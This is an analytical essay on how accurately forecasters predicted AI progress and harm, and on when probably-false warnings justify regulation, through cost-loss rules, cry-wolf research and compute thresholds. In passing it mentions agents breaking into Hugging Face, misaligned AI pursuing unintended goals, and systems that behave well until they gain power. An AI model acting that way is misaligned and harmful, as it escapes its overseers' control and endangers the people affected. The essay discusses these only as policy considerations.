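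Both groups were too optimistic about green technology, the experts more so. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Across all the resolved questions, superforecasters were about as accurate as experts answering questions in their own fields. Individuals in both groups did no better than simply predicting that nothing would change or that the current trend would continue. One reason is that many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen, which also makes forecasters who never expect trouble look better than they are.

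The institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on these questions and their views on catastrophe. Critics of AI warnings therefore can't present the superforecasters' low estimates as the view of people who had understood AI better. Defenders of the warnings can point out that the experts, as a group, feared AI more and underestimated its progress less. But the institute measured accuracy across all subjects, including hydrogen, so this result doesn't show whether the people who were right about AI were also more afraid of it.

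Later forecasters made a different mistake, and neither cautious nor enthusiastic forecasts about AI have been reliably accurate. Respondents to a survey about 2025 expected the best model to score 88 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, but it scored 81. They also underestimated the AI companies' combined revenue by a factor of about two. Planned Obsolescence, a blog about AI, reports the same pattern in forecasts its writer registered in December 2024.

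The institute runs a continuing panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that the vast majority of the panel's forecasts were far more conservative than AI company leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence. About half of the variation in the experts' answers came from disagreement between experts, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty.

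In 2026 the panel forecast when AI would outperform nearly all professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reported in June that, assuming this happens before 2100, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047. Superforecasters therefore no longer give later dates than experts. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* adds that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. The panel's long timelines are therefore weak evidence against the company leaders' forecasts, though the leaders' own dates have often been much too early.

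### Two opposite mistakes about biology

Forecasters also underestimated AI's progress on written biology tests. For a 2025 study, the institute asked 46 biology and biosecurity experts and 22 skilled generalist forecasters to estimate the chance of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that would kill more than 100,000 people. The median expert estimate was 0.3 per cent, rising to 1.5 per cent if an AI could match a top team of virologists on a written test about troubleshooting experiments.

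In a Forecasting Research Institute survey, most participants thought no language model would match a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test until after 2030. The institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025, within months of the survey.

Forecasters then overestimated how much models would help beginners in a laboratory. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the result of Active Site's trial. The table gives each group's median forecast of the share of beginners who would complete all three core tasks.

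| | Internet only | With models |
|---|---|---|
| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The 30 biosecurity experts were in between. The groups were small and the differences between them weren't statistically significant, but the order held in more than three-quarters of Parry and colleagues' random resamples of the data. Superforecasters predicted this trial best, although they had been the worst at predicting AI's test scores. A general tendency to expect little change would explain both results. Knowing the subject didn't help the virologists, perhaps because experienced people forget how hard laboratory work is for a beginner.

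Three months later, Parry and colleagues told the forecasters the result and asked again about an epidemic in 2028. Of the 65 who answered, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it and 9 raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent. Among the 15 most accurate forecasters, the median fell from 0.18 to 0.10 per cent.

The figure of 0.3 per cent before the trial is odd, because by the time Parry and colleagues asked, o3 had already passed the virology test, which was supposed to raise the risk to 1.5 per cent. The two studies had slightly different participants and wording, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. But people seem to have treated a pass as an important warning sign while it was hypothetical and given it much less weight once it happened.

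The forecasters also predicted that if Active Site repeated its trial with 2026 models, which could happen soon, 7 per cent of the beginners with access to models would finish the core tasks. They expected 11 per cent in a 2030 trial.

### AI 2027 and the sceptics

In April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and several co-authors published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story in which AI takes over programming early in 2027 and superintelligence follows within the year. In the AXRP podcast episode *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said they had wanted the story to be as plausible as such a detailed story could be. Its dates were close to Kokotajlo's median forecast when they began writing. Lifland's own median for full automation of coding was 2030, so the scenario shouldn't count as his best guess.

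In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project graded its own forecast by comparing actual with predicted progress on each quantity. It had expected the best SWE-bench score to rise from 72 to 85 per cent by mid-2025. The score reached 74.5, a gain of 2.5 points instead of 13, or about a fifth of the predicted pace. OpenAI's revenue, however, reached about $20 billion a year, above the predicted $18 billion.

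Overall, they put progress at roughly 65 per cent of the predicted pace. At that speed, an event the story places 21 months after publication would happen after about 32 months. They averaged by category because nearly half of the predictions were about computing power. Averaging the predictions individually would have given them a better grade, 75 per cent.

They graded their prediction about danger more generously. In the story, the leading AI of late 2025 could offer "substantial help" to terrorists designing biological weapons, and they judged this to be on track because OpenAI and Anthropic had raised their models' risk levels. But both companies had done so only as a precaution, and Active Site's trial that summer found no clear benefit for beginners.

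In August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* raised the figure to between 70 and 90 per cent, with 75 as the working number. The increase doesn't show that AI sped up, because the forecasters had also dropped older predictions from the calculation, including the one about SWE-bench. Their biggest numerical error was about how much the public would care about AI. They also acknowledged that China had apparently not merged its AI projects as the story expected.

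Taylor's review covers many more people and judges believers and sceptics by the same rule. She finds that most of the predictions about 2025 overestimated AI, the opposite of the tournament's result. The results probably differ because the institute asked everyone the same questions, whereas Taylor collected statements that people had volunteered. She notes that people who make striking short-term predictions tend to expect a lot from AI.

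| Prediction | Taylor's verdict | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk, 2024: AI will probably be smarter than any single human in 2025 | Mostly false | Not borne out on time |
| Dario Amodei, 2025: AI will write 90 per cent of code within six months | False in the relevant sense | Not borne out on time |
| Gary Marcus, 2025: no system will solve more than four of a set list of tasks by the end of the year | Correct | Borne out |
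| Miles Brundage, 2025: AI able to cause a very serious incident seems likely to arrive this year | Likely false | Unproven in 2025, possibly a few months late |

Marcus deserves credit for making a claim with a number and a date, but it is a single claim and he gave no probability, so it can't show how well calibrated he is. His April 2026 bet that Mythos was probably not as bad as Anthropic said is much harder to score.

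Taylor's verdict on Brundage depends on how we read Brundage's prediction. Brundage defined a very serious incident as one that does billions in damage or kills hundreds of people, but he predicted only the ability to cause one, so the lack of such an incident in 2025 doesn't refute him. If Mythos has that ability, it came just over three months later than he predicted.

Sceptics can be as vague as the people they criticise. *My AI Predictions for 2027* forecasts that by the end of that year "nothing particularly scary happens", apart from scariness that comes from hype. It is good that a sceptic made this forecast publicly, but one reader could say that the Hugging Face break-in has already refuted it, while another could dismiss the break-in as hype.

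### From abilities to harm

Kokotajlo is the clearest case of a forecaster who predicted AI's abilities better than its harms. In 2021 he forecast the next five years of AI. Alexander, who helped write *AI 2027*, jokes in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that "he got it all right", then lists the exceptions. AI beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2022, three years earlier than Kokotajlo had expected, and the rise in AI propaganda he predicted did not happen.

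Kokotajlo's error about propaganda matters more here. He foresaw systems that could write well but misjudged what propagandists would do with them. Jack Clark, who like Kokotajlo understood the technology unusually well, made a similar mistake about the timing of harm from GPT-2.

A good record of forecasting harm is just as limited. Kapoor and Narayanan were right about LLaMA and misinformation because of how people distribute and consume falsehoods. That gives them little special authority on whether the next model will be able to break into a bank's computer systems.

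Forecasts of harm are also harder to grade. A commenter on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* noted that people can rigorously check forecasts of benchmarks and revenue, but can't grade a claim that a model is safely aligned with its developer's aims until something goes wrong. Published scorecards therefore mostly cover abilities and revenue, and a reader can easily mistake a good score on those for good judgement about danger.

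### Probabilities of extinction

In a 2024 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor argued that estimates of the chance that AI will wipe out humanity are too unreliable to guide policy. A forecaster can get a probability from similar past events, a well-tested theory or personal judgement. AI has never caused an extinction, and no such theory exists for calculating the probability that it will, so forecasters have only their judgement. Superforecasters' success on ordinary political and economic questions isn't evidence that they can tell a risk of 1 in 100 from one of 1 in 10,000.

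If AI has not caused human extinction by 2100, the AI experts' forecast of 3 per cent will get a Brier score of 0.0009, and the superforecasters' forecast of 0.38 per cent will get about 0.00001. Both scores are excellent, since zero is perfect, and the difference between them would barely affect an average over many questions.

The wording of a question can affect forecasts more than knowledge of AI does. When the institute asked members of the public for the odds of extinction instead of a percentage, their estimates fell by a factor of about a million. One of its employees thought the effect would be smaller among experts and superforecasters, but the tournament hadn't tested that. Participants who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high ones for biology and nuclear war, which suggests that temperament has some influence.

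Researchers who run these tournaments accept part of the criticism. Two years before the essay, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock wrote in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) that tournaments are poorly suited to such risks because feedback is slow and good short-term proxies are hard to find. They wanted forecasting to continue with better questions and explanations.

The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. The worried group put the chance of AI causing an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 per cent, and the sceptics put it at 0.12 per cent. The institute asked them to look for questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would most change their minds. If the two groups agree on such questions, later evidence can narrow the gap between them even though nobody can score their original estimates.

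Others defend the use of numbers. Alexander had argued earlier in 2024 that a probability is a clearer way of saying what people otherwise express with words such as "unlikely". A lawmaker who refuses to use any number still has to decide whether to act on the risk, and that decision implies a rough estimate.

This reply is right about clear communication, but it doesn't make the estimates accurate. Narayanan and Kapoor have a good case against any rule that would make sense if the estimate were 3 per cent but not if it were 0.38 per cent. Their argument applies equally to a critic who cites 0.12 per cent as proof that the danger is negligible. It is much weaker against forecasts of particular abilities by particular dates, which people can test and score.

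### What a speaker stands to gain

Some critics would ignore the companies' warnings, however accurate past ones were, because of who is giving them. Jones calls such warnings "criti-hype", exaggerated self-criticism that advertises how powerful a technology is. He suspects that a warning of a new catastrophe may really be about an upcoming stock-market listing, and that calls for regulation may be meant to raise smaller rivals' costs.

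A September 2026 column from GZERO Media, a news organisation that covers world politics, suggests another motive. Anthropic and OpenAI are preparing to sell shares to the public while struggling to finance and build data centres. A company that can't expand as fast as it planned loses less by calling for a slowdown. The columnist thinks the companies exaggerate real risks, sometimes without realising it.

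A warning is weaker evidence when whoever gives it stands to gain from it, though it may still be true. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that a new model is dangerous. If its developer would issue a warning 90 per cent of the time when the model is dangerous and 60 per cent of the time when it isn't, a warning raises the probability only to 27 per cent. If an employee would resign in protest 30 per cent of the time when the model is dangerous and 3 per cent of the time when it isn't, a resignation raises the probability from 20 to 71 per cent.

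If fear sells, a developer that issues no warning gives up free publicity. On the same figures, its silence should therefore lower the probability to about 6 per cent, an implication critics rarely draw. Few critics would trust an AI company's silence that much, because they reasonably suspect that companies also profit from reassuring customers and regulators. But if companies have a commercial motive both to alarm and to reassure, that motive can't be a reason to discount only the alarming statements.

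Jacob Coxon's warning was against his interest. He resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, reportedly before his shares had vested, and wrote that AI companies were "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team there, agreed with him and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at around 10 per cent. Hubinger didn't resign, so he gave up less by speaking out.

Coxon's sacrifice is good evidence that he was sincere, but much weaker evidence that he was right. When an interviewer pressed him on how the harm would happen, he mentioned a new virus or a "hacking spree" against infrastructure, which outsiders had been discussing for years. AI companies also employ thousands of people, so even if each had only a small chance of resigning over a danger that wasn't there, somebody probably would. Several independent resignations by people who had seen the same test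 results would be far more informative, especially if they described the results.

Delays can also cost a company money, though outsiders can't easily judge how much. Anthropic gave up about two months of public sales when it held back Mythos, but a company short of computing power might have had to limit sales anyway. A delay is more convincing when the company publishes the test result that caused it, because others can then check the result, whatever the motive.

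### Which records should count

A forecaster's record should count only towards claims of the same kind. A record of predicting test results and dates is useful for judging forecasts of the next model's abilities. For forecasts of whether a model would help someone make biological weapons, a record of predicting laboratory trials is more relevant than one of predicting exam scores, as the virology test and Active Site's trial showed. Nobody has a record worth much on large-scale harm from AI, because no such event has happened, so warnings and reassurances about it have to be judged on the reasons behind them.

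To count toward a forecaster's record, a prediction must have been public before the outcome, with a stated probability, and specific enough to test. The record should include predictions that something would not happen, and it should include misses, because hits alone don't show how accurate the forecaster is. Several predictions about the same surge in language models should count as little more than one. The forecaster should also have been more accurate than someone who simply assumed that the current trend would continue, which is harder than it sounds, since the individual participants in the 2022 tournament were not.

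Ideally, rival forecasters answer the same questions and someone with no stake in the result grades them. The institute's tournament comes closest to this. *AI 2027* has dates, numbers and published misses, but the people who wrote it also grade it. Marcus's prediction about 2025 has a clear test and an outside grader, but judging his calibration would take a few dozen more like it. The speaker's motives matter most when there is no such record and outsiders cannot check the evidence.

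## When a warning that may be false justifies a rule

Lawmakers can sensibly act on a warning that is probably false if the precaution is a small burden and the harm would be large. Weather forecasters have used this idea since at least 1922, when *Predictability and economic value* dates the method to work by Ångström. For example, a road authority has to decide each winter evening whether to pay for salt before anyone knows if the roads will freeze.

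### The cost-loss rule

Suppose a precaution costs C whether or not the harm comes, and prevents a loss L that would otherwise happen with probability p. Doing nothing costs L if the harm comes and zero if it doesn't, which averages p × L. The precaution is cheaper on average when C is less than p × L, or

p > C / L

In an example from Palmer and Richardson's *Decisions, decisions…!*, a precaution against bad weather costs a tenth of the loss it would prevent, so people should take it whenever the chance of bad weather is above 10 per cent. Someone who acts on many forecasts just above 10 per cent will waste the money about nine times in ten but still come out slightly ahead.

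A regulation rarely prevents all of a loss, so L has to be only the part it would prevent. Suppose a regulation costs $1 billion and would halve a loss of $200 billion. It would prevent $100 billion, so it is worth adopting if the probability of the harm is above 1 per cent. If the true probability is 2 per cent, 49 of every 50 such warnings will prove false on average, but acting on all 50 will still save twice what it costs. If each regulation cost $10 billion instead, the threshold would rise to 10 per cent and the same warnings would no longer justify acting.

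| Regulation | Threshold | Cost of acting on 50 warnings | Loss prevented, if one is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costs $1 billion, prevents half the loss | 1% | $50 billion | $100 billion |
| Costs $10 billion, prevents half the loss | 10% | $500 billion | $100 billion |
| Costs $1 billion, prevents a twentieth of the loss | 10% | $50 billion | $10 billion |

The last row resembles OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-2, a precaution that imposed little burden and could not have prevented much harm. Critics of a proposed regulation may therefore make a stronger case by showing that its supporters underestimate its burden or overestimate the harm it would prevent than by listing past false alarms.

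The method also makes assumptions that fit road salt better than AI. *Predictability and economic value* points out two of them, that people can express the consequences in numbers and that they care only about the long-run average. A country that would struggle to recover from a $200 billion loss might reasonably pay more than the average loss to avoid it, as homeowners do when they buy fire insurance, and that would lower the threshold.

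### What a record of false alarms can change

Past false alarms are mainly evidence about p. GPT-2's harmlessness doesn't affect how much harm an epidemic would do, or what companies would spend to comply with a regulation. But forecasters who have repeatedly exaggerated the scale of harm, as the Y2K experts probably did, may be exaggerating it again. If the real loss is a tenth of the one they describe, a threshold of 1 per cent rises to 10 per cent.

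Only a long record of false warnings can show that p is below the threshold for a low-cost regulation. If warnings of a certain kind are right 1 per cent of the time, the chance that 300 in a row will prove false is still about 5 per cent (0.99^300). Critics would therefore need about 300 false alarms, and no true ones, to show with 95 per cent confidence that such warnings are right less than 1 per cent of the time. For a threshold of 10 per cent, they would need only 29.

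There have been only a handful of model generations since GPT-2, far fewer than either number, and companies released several of them with safeguards. The record is therefore a better argument against expensive regulations than against cheap ones. Critics who think the probability is below 1 per cent need other evidence, such as tests showing that the model lacks the ability.

### The cost of crying wolf

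Roulston and Smith, in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, apply the cost-loss rule to Aesop's fable. If six villagers each lose an hour's work at $10 an hour, answering the boy's cry costs them $60. A wolf would eat three sheep worth $600 in total. The boy should therefore call whenever he thinks the chance of a wolf is above 10 per cent, even if up to nine in ten of his cries are false. The villagers stopped responding after two or three false alarms, and Roulston and Smith suggest that the boy's mistake was overestimating their rationality. This defence works only if the boy was honest, and part of Marcus's charge against AI companies is that they are dishonest.

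If each false alarm makes people less willing to respond to the next one, it has a further cost. Call that cost D, and let B be the loss that the regulation would prevent. The regulation then pays only if

p > (C + D) / (B + D)

With C at $1 billion, B at $100 billion and D at $1 billion, the threshold rises from 1 per cent to just under 2 per cent, so a warning with a 2 per cent chance of being true barely justifies the rule. If D is $5 billion, the threshold is nearly 6 per cent and the same warning does not justify it.

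The best evidence that D can be large comes from American tornadoes. Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared areas with different false-alarm ratios (the share of warnings that no tornado followed) from 1986 to 2004. Where the ratio was one standard deviation higher, expected deaths were 12 to 29 per cent higher and injuries 14 to 32 per cent higher. Longer warning times reduced casualties by about as much, so they thought the weather service could not reduce casualties by warning less often to avoid false alarms, or more often to miss fewer tornadoes.

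Casualty figures can't show whether people heard a warning and ignored it. Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015) note in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* that much of the earlier research on hurricanes, floods and tornadoes had found no cry-wolf effect, even though 74 per cent of recent tornado warnings had been false. They surveyed people within a month of severe weather and found that those in counties with more false alarms were less likely to take shelter. But about 65 per cent of respondents said false alarms were rare or unknown in their area, and their impressions did not predict what they did. It isn't clear how false alarms could discourage people from sheltering if they hadn't noticed them. Trainor and colleagues advised significant caution about the link between false alarms and people's responses.

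In an experiment reported in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) varied the rate of false alarms directly. Participants decided each night whether to salt a town's roads, using advice from a computer aid whose false alarm rate differed between groups. Very high rates led to worse decisions, but so did very low ones, probably because an aid that seldom gives a false alarm also misses more freezing nights. Reducing the rate slightly made no significant difference. Adding the probability of freezing to the advice improved both the decisions and people's willingness to follow the advice.

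*Cry Wolf or Equivocate?* also found that probabilities persuaded people to act more often than flat recommendations did, because a recommendation that sounds certain loses more credibility when nothing happens. Giving both worked nearly as well. For AI developers, the lesson is to publish a probability, such as "2 per cent", instead of "substantial risk" or "cannot rule out".

Forecasters could also warn less often. Roulston and Smith modelled this by assuming that the share of people who comply equals the forecaster's threshold, so a service that warned only when the probability was above 60 per cent would get 60 per cent compliance. If precautions are cheap and all forecast probabilities are equally common, the best threshold is about 58 per cent, close to the 60 per cent that Britain's severe weather service used for its early warnings. But for rare events, raising the threshold reduces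 the expected cost by less than 5 per cent when people are very intolerant of false alarms, because forecasters are hardly ever that sure of a rare disaster. An AI developer that warned only when it was at least 60 per cent sure of a catastrophe would almost never warn anyone.

The weather studies are only a rough guide to AI policy. People decide within minutes whether to act on a tornado warning, whereas companies have to obey a regulation whether or not they believe the warning behind it. A cry-wolf effect would instead make legislators less willing to pass the next regulation. Roose described that reaction in 2024, but the studies don't measure it.

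### Regulations that outlast the danger

Clark later had doubts about giving regulators power because he believes governments seldom give it back. If he is right, the true cost of a regulation is much higher than its first-year cost. Suppose a regulation costs $1 billion a year and the danger it addresses lasts only one year. If the regulation lapses after that year, the threshold in the earlier example is 1 per cent. If it stays in force for 20 years, it costs $20 billion and the threshold is 20 per cent.

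Genetic engineering is the best-known counterexample. In February 1975, scientists met at Asilomar in California to discuss recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. They agreed to resume experiments they had paused, with stricter containment for those that seemed riskier. The US National Institutes of Health issued guidelines based on this approach in 1976 and began relaxing them within a few years, as experience suggested the risks were smaller than scientists had feared.

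Asilomar shows that restrictions can be loosened after they are adopted, but those restrictions were unusually easy to loosen. They were conditions on research funding, which the funding agency could revise without a new law, and the scientists they restricted also advised on the risk. A licensing authority with its own staff and statute would probably be harder to scale back.

The history of encryption is less favorable to Clark's argument. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan recall that the US government restricted exports of encryption software, proposed a guaranteed way for officials to read private messages, and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer. Court rulings and executive action eventually reversed these restrictions. But Kapoor and Narayanan also give an example that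 supports Clark. Terrorist attacks after the invention of dynamite helped lead to expanded FBI surveillance.

Lawmakers can reduce the harm from a regulation that is hard to repeal by giving it an expiry date or by stating which test result would end it. They also have to consider that some results of inaction can't be reversed, such as the publication of a model's weights.

### Counting regulatory false alarms

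How much the ratchet matters depends partly on how often governments regulate harmless things. For *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, Hansen and Tickner searched the literature and interviewed experts, collecting 88 cases in health and environmental policy that somebody had called a regulatory false alarm. They counted a case as a false alarm only if authorities had acted on the suspected risk and later science showed, with at least 67 per cent confidence, that the risk did not exist.

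Only four of the 88 cases met the test for a false alarm: the American response to swine flu in 1976, and restrictions connected with the sweetener saccharin, food irradiation and southern corn leaf blight. About a third turned out to be real risks. Acid rain, for example, had damaged high-altitude spruce and fir forests in the eastern United States. In another third, Hansen and Tickner thought "the jury is still out". The rest included alarms that had never led to regulation and cases where reducing one risk had created another. They concluded that the fear of false alarms is misplaced.

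The 88 cases are critics' allegations, though, most of them from a few publications. Four out of 88 is therefore mainly evidence that critics had chosen many weak examples, not an error rate for regulators. A fair estimate of that rate would start with a random sample of regulations.

The definition also makes false alarms hard to find. Hansen and Tickner counted unresolved cases as "not a false positive", but science rarely proves that something is safe. They mention that the International Agency for Research on Cancer had listed only one substance as probably not carcinogenic. If we count only the roughly 29 real risks and the four false alarms, the share of false alarms rises to about 12 per cent. The definition excludes the false claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism, because no government restricted the vaccine, although the claim did harm by leading some parents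 to refuse it.

Hansen and Tickner were not neutral judges either. The European Environment Agency published their chapter in a series called *Late lessons from early warnings*, whose first volume covered only warnings that governments had ignored. Its editors had asked industry for examples of unnecessary precautions and received none that they considered suitable. This gives Hansen and Tickner some support, but it depends on the editors' own judgment of what was suitable.

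Even an accurate count of false alarms would not show how many regulations were mistakes. If governments regulate when a warning has at least a 10 per cent chance of being true, most of the rules they adopt near that threshold should turn out to have been unnecessary. A government with almost no false alarms is probably waiting for too much proof. But an unnecessary precaution can do serious harm, as in 1976, when the response to swine flu caused some deaths.

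### Waiting for evidence

Waiting is valuable if the evidence will arrive before the harm. Suppose a $1 billion regulation would prevent a $100 billion loss, and there is a 2 per cent chance that the danger is real. Regulating now gains $1 billion on average, which is the $2 billion of expected loss it prevents minus its cost. If a test next year will show whether the danger is real, and the regulation would work equally well then, the government can wait and pay for it only if the danger is real. Waiting then gains 0.02 × ($100 billion − $1 billion), or $1.98 billion, on average. If the harm would come before the test result, waiting gains nothing. In this example, waiting is better if a real danger has less than roughly an even chance of causing harm before the result arrives.

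Some uncertainty won't go away however long a government waits. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor illustrate this by contrasting an asteroid strike with nuclear war. In early 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further measurements settled whether it would. An analyst who puts the chance of nuclear war in the next decade at 10 per cent is unlikely to learn much more by watching for another year.

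AI warnings involve both kinds of uncertainty. Whether a model can help beginners make a virus is like the asteroid question, because another laboratory trial could answer it. Whether anyone will try is closer to the question about war. Narayanan and Kapoor put catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI disastrously pursues a goal its makers did not intend, in the first group. They argue that a system that took orders too literally would fail in less important jobs before anyone trusted it with dangerous ones. They acknowledge that a system that behaves well until it has power is a harder case, but regard it as an engineering problem that testing can address.

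Models change faster than researchers can gather some of the evidence about them. By the time Active Site's results came out, companies had released better models. If lawmakers wait for each trial, they could always be one generation behind. A regulation that imposes little burden and produces evidence, such as a duty to report incidents, can therefore be worthwhile even if it prevents no harm directly. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to consider the effect on evidence in every AI policy. They note that this can count for or against open weights, since open weights help outside researchers study risks, but a company that keeps its model on its own servers can more easily monitor how people use it.

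### Precaution and resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor think governments should not use cost-benefit calculations to decide how to respond to possible AI catastrophes. They doubt the probabilities, as they do in their work on extinction forecasts, and they doubt the other numbers too. In their view, nobody can reliably estimate the benefits people lose when a regulation keeps a model from them, and a regulation meant to prevent a catastrophe might make one more likely. They also argue that a liberal state should not restrict people's freedom because of a controversial belief that reasonable people can reject.

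They recommend resilience, or preparing society to limit and recover from harm wherever it comes from. Governments would fund research on risks, protect whistleblowers, build early-warning systems and help software makers use AI to defend their products. In the later essay, Kapoor and Narayanan add security testing for hospitals, schools and power grids, and better screening of orders for synthetic DNA. They oppose nonproliferation, their term for using measures such as licences or bans on open weights to limit who can obtain powerful AI. The knowledge needed to build such models is already widespread, and a breakthrough that made training cheap could make the whole policy fail at once.

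The case for precaution is strongest where recovery would come too late. The later essay responds to the writer Derek Thompson, who argues that AI differs from earlier technologies because new abilities can surprise even its developers, and that this justifies extraordinary restrictions. Kapoor and Narayanan partly agree. They predict that AI will change the economy slowly because organisations take years to adopt it, but acknowledge that an attacker doesn't have to wait for organisations to do so.

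Their alternative, resilience, also requires the cost-loss calculation. A government that spends $1 billion on protecting hospitals from AI-assisted hacking can't spend it on nurses, so it has to judge roughly how likely the attacks are and how much damage they would do. Resilience is easier to justify mainly because much of it also helps against ordinary hackers and natural epidemics, so the spending is more likely to be useful.

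The two approaches also depend on each other. Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that publicly available models are at most a few months behind the best ones. If so, withholding a model, as Anthropic did with Mythos, gives defenders only those few months. Kapoor and Narayanan consider testing before release a fairly mild intervention that could also give defenders time to prepare.

The weakest recommendation in *AI as Normal Technology* is to promote open models. The paper admits that this could make a superintelligent AI harder to control, but advises governments to do it cautiously and be ready to change course. A government can change its policy on future releases, but it can't withdraw a model that thousands of people have already downloaded. The paper's other measures don't have this problem, and people with very different expectations of AI can support them. *AI is Not Normal Technology*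 calls the paper's view of AI "deeply wrong" but accepts that its policy conclusions may be correct.

### Tiny probabilities of vast losses

Narayanan and Kapoor's objection to cost-benefit calculations is strongest when the risk is human extinction. Suppose a lawmaker values a life at $10 million. Eight billion deaths would then be a loss of $80 quadrillion, and a $1 billion regulation that halved the risk would be worth its cost if the probability of extinction were above 1 in 40 million. For a $1 trillion regulation, the threshold would be 1 in 40,000. No forecaster has a record that could distinguish 1 in 40 million from 1 in 40 billion, so a lawmaker could use this calculation to justify almost any regulation.

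This test could also justify rejecting the regulation, since an opponent could claim a similarly tiny chance that the regulation itself would cause the catastrophe, for instance by concentrating AI in a few companies whose failure would endanger everyone. Some people consider extinction infinitely bad because it would also prevent all future lives. If the loss L is infinite, C / L is zero for any finite cost C, and the test justifies every regulation with any chance of helping.

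This problem doesn't extend to every warning about a large loss. The regulation in the first example is justified only if the probability of the loss is above 1 per cent. A probability of that size is difficult to estimate, but laboratory trials, capability evaluations and scored forecasts can help. When a measure is justified only by a probability far too small for anyone to check, lawmakers should ask whether smaller and more likely harms would also justify it. Cyberattacks alone might justify incident reporting, but probably not a worldwide ban on training larger models, so supporters of a ban need good evidence that the chance of extinction is well above 1 in 40,000.

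## How actual rules treat the next generation of models

Lawmakers usually choose a trigger, such as an amount of computing power or a test result, rather than estimate the probability of disaster before each new model, as the cost-loss rule would require. Any developer that reaches the trigger takes on certain duties. Choosing a trigger means forecasting which models will be dangerous. If the forecast is wrong, the damage depends on what the rule required developers to do and how easy the rule is to change.

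### Stopping at the next model

The simplest trigger for a restriction is a model more powerful than the last one. The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter published eight days after GPT-4's release, asked all AI labs to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It called on governments to impose a moratorium if the labs refused. During the pause, the labs and outside experts would write shared safety protocols to make new systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt".

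The request rested on a forecast that systems beyond GPT-4 would be too unpredictable to build without such protocols. If that forecast was wrong, the pause would have delayed better models by at least six months and could also have affected competition. Spinellis, in *The hypocritical call to pause giant AI*, objected that setting the limit exactly at GPT-4 would give OpenAI's rivals time to catch up, and that many of the letter's signatories worked for those rivals.

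The letter's greater weakness was that it set a minimum of six months for the proposed moratorium but no end date. A lab can hardly prove beyond a reasonable doubt that a model it has not trained is safe, so labs might never have been able to show that a harmless next generation was harmless. The labs did not stop, but that April Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time, so the first months of a pause might have had little effect on OpenAI.

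More than three years later, AI companies' own employees made a milder request. "Pacing the Frontier" appeared on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. The employees wanted the American government to help build tools for slowing AI down, to be used only if necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026) describes these as technical and governance tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

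In the letter that Mowshowitz reprints in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, the employees wrote that the leading companies think they may be close to automating AI research, but acknowledged that nobody can easily predict how much this would speed up progress. To support their request, one need only believe that a slowdown may someday be worth having. If it never is, governments will have paid for some monitoring equipment and negotiations that they did not use. But a government with these tools would still have to decide when to use them, and would then face the same dispute over evidence as in 2023.

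### Computing power

Computing power is the only trigger a regulator can apply before a model exists, because developers know roughly how much they will use before training starts. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer of such a model has to notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and guard against theft.

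Meta's Llama 3.1 405B shows where such lines fall. Meta trained its 405 billion parameters on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so the rule of six operations per parameter per token gives

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25

That is nearly four times the European threshold, and the model has caused no catastrophe. The Act requires the developer of such a model to look for dangers, and finding none is a normal outcome. It does not label the model dangerous or forbid its release.

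| Operations | Measure | What crossing the line meant | How the number could change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23 | The Future Society's proposal, 2023 | Audits and security duties | Governments never adopted it |
| 10^25 | EU AI Act | Testing, risk reduction, incident reports | The Commission can amend it without a new law |
| 10^26 | President Biden's executive order, 2023 | Reports to the federal government | President Trump revoked the order in January 2025 |
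| 10^26, and over $100 million in cost | California's SB 1047, 2024 | Safety plans, audits, liability | A state agency could have revised the figure from 2027 |
| 10^26 | California's SB 53, 2025 | Published safety plans, incident reports | The legislature, with yearly advice from a state department |

The proposed threshold of 10^23 is the closest in the table to a regulatory false alarm, because models in public use had already passed it. Adopting it would have led to audits of many harmless systems, including those of small developers and universities.

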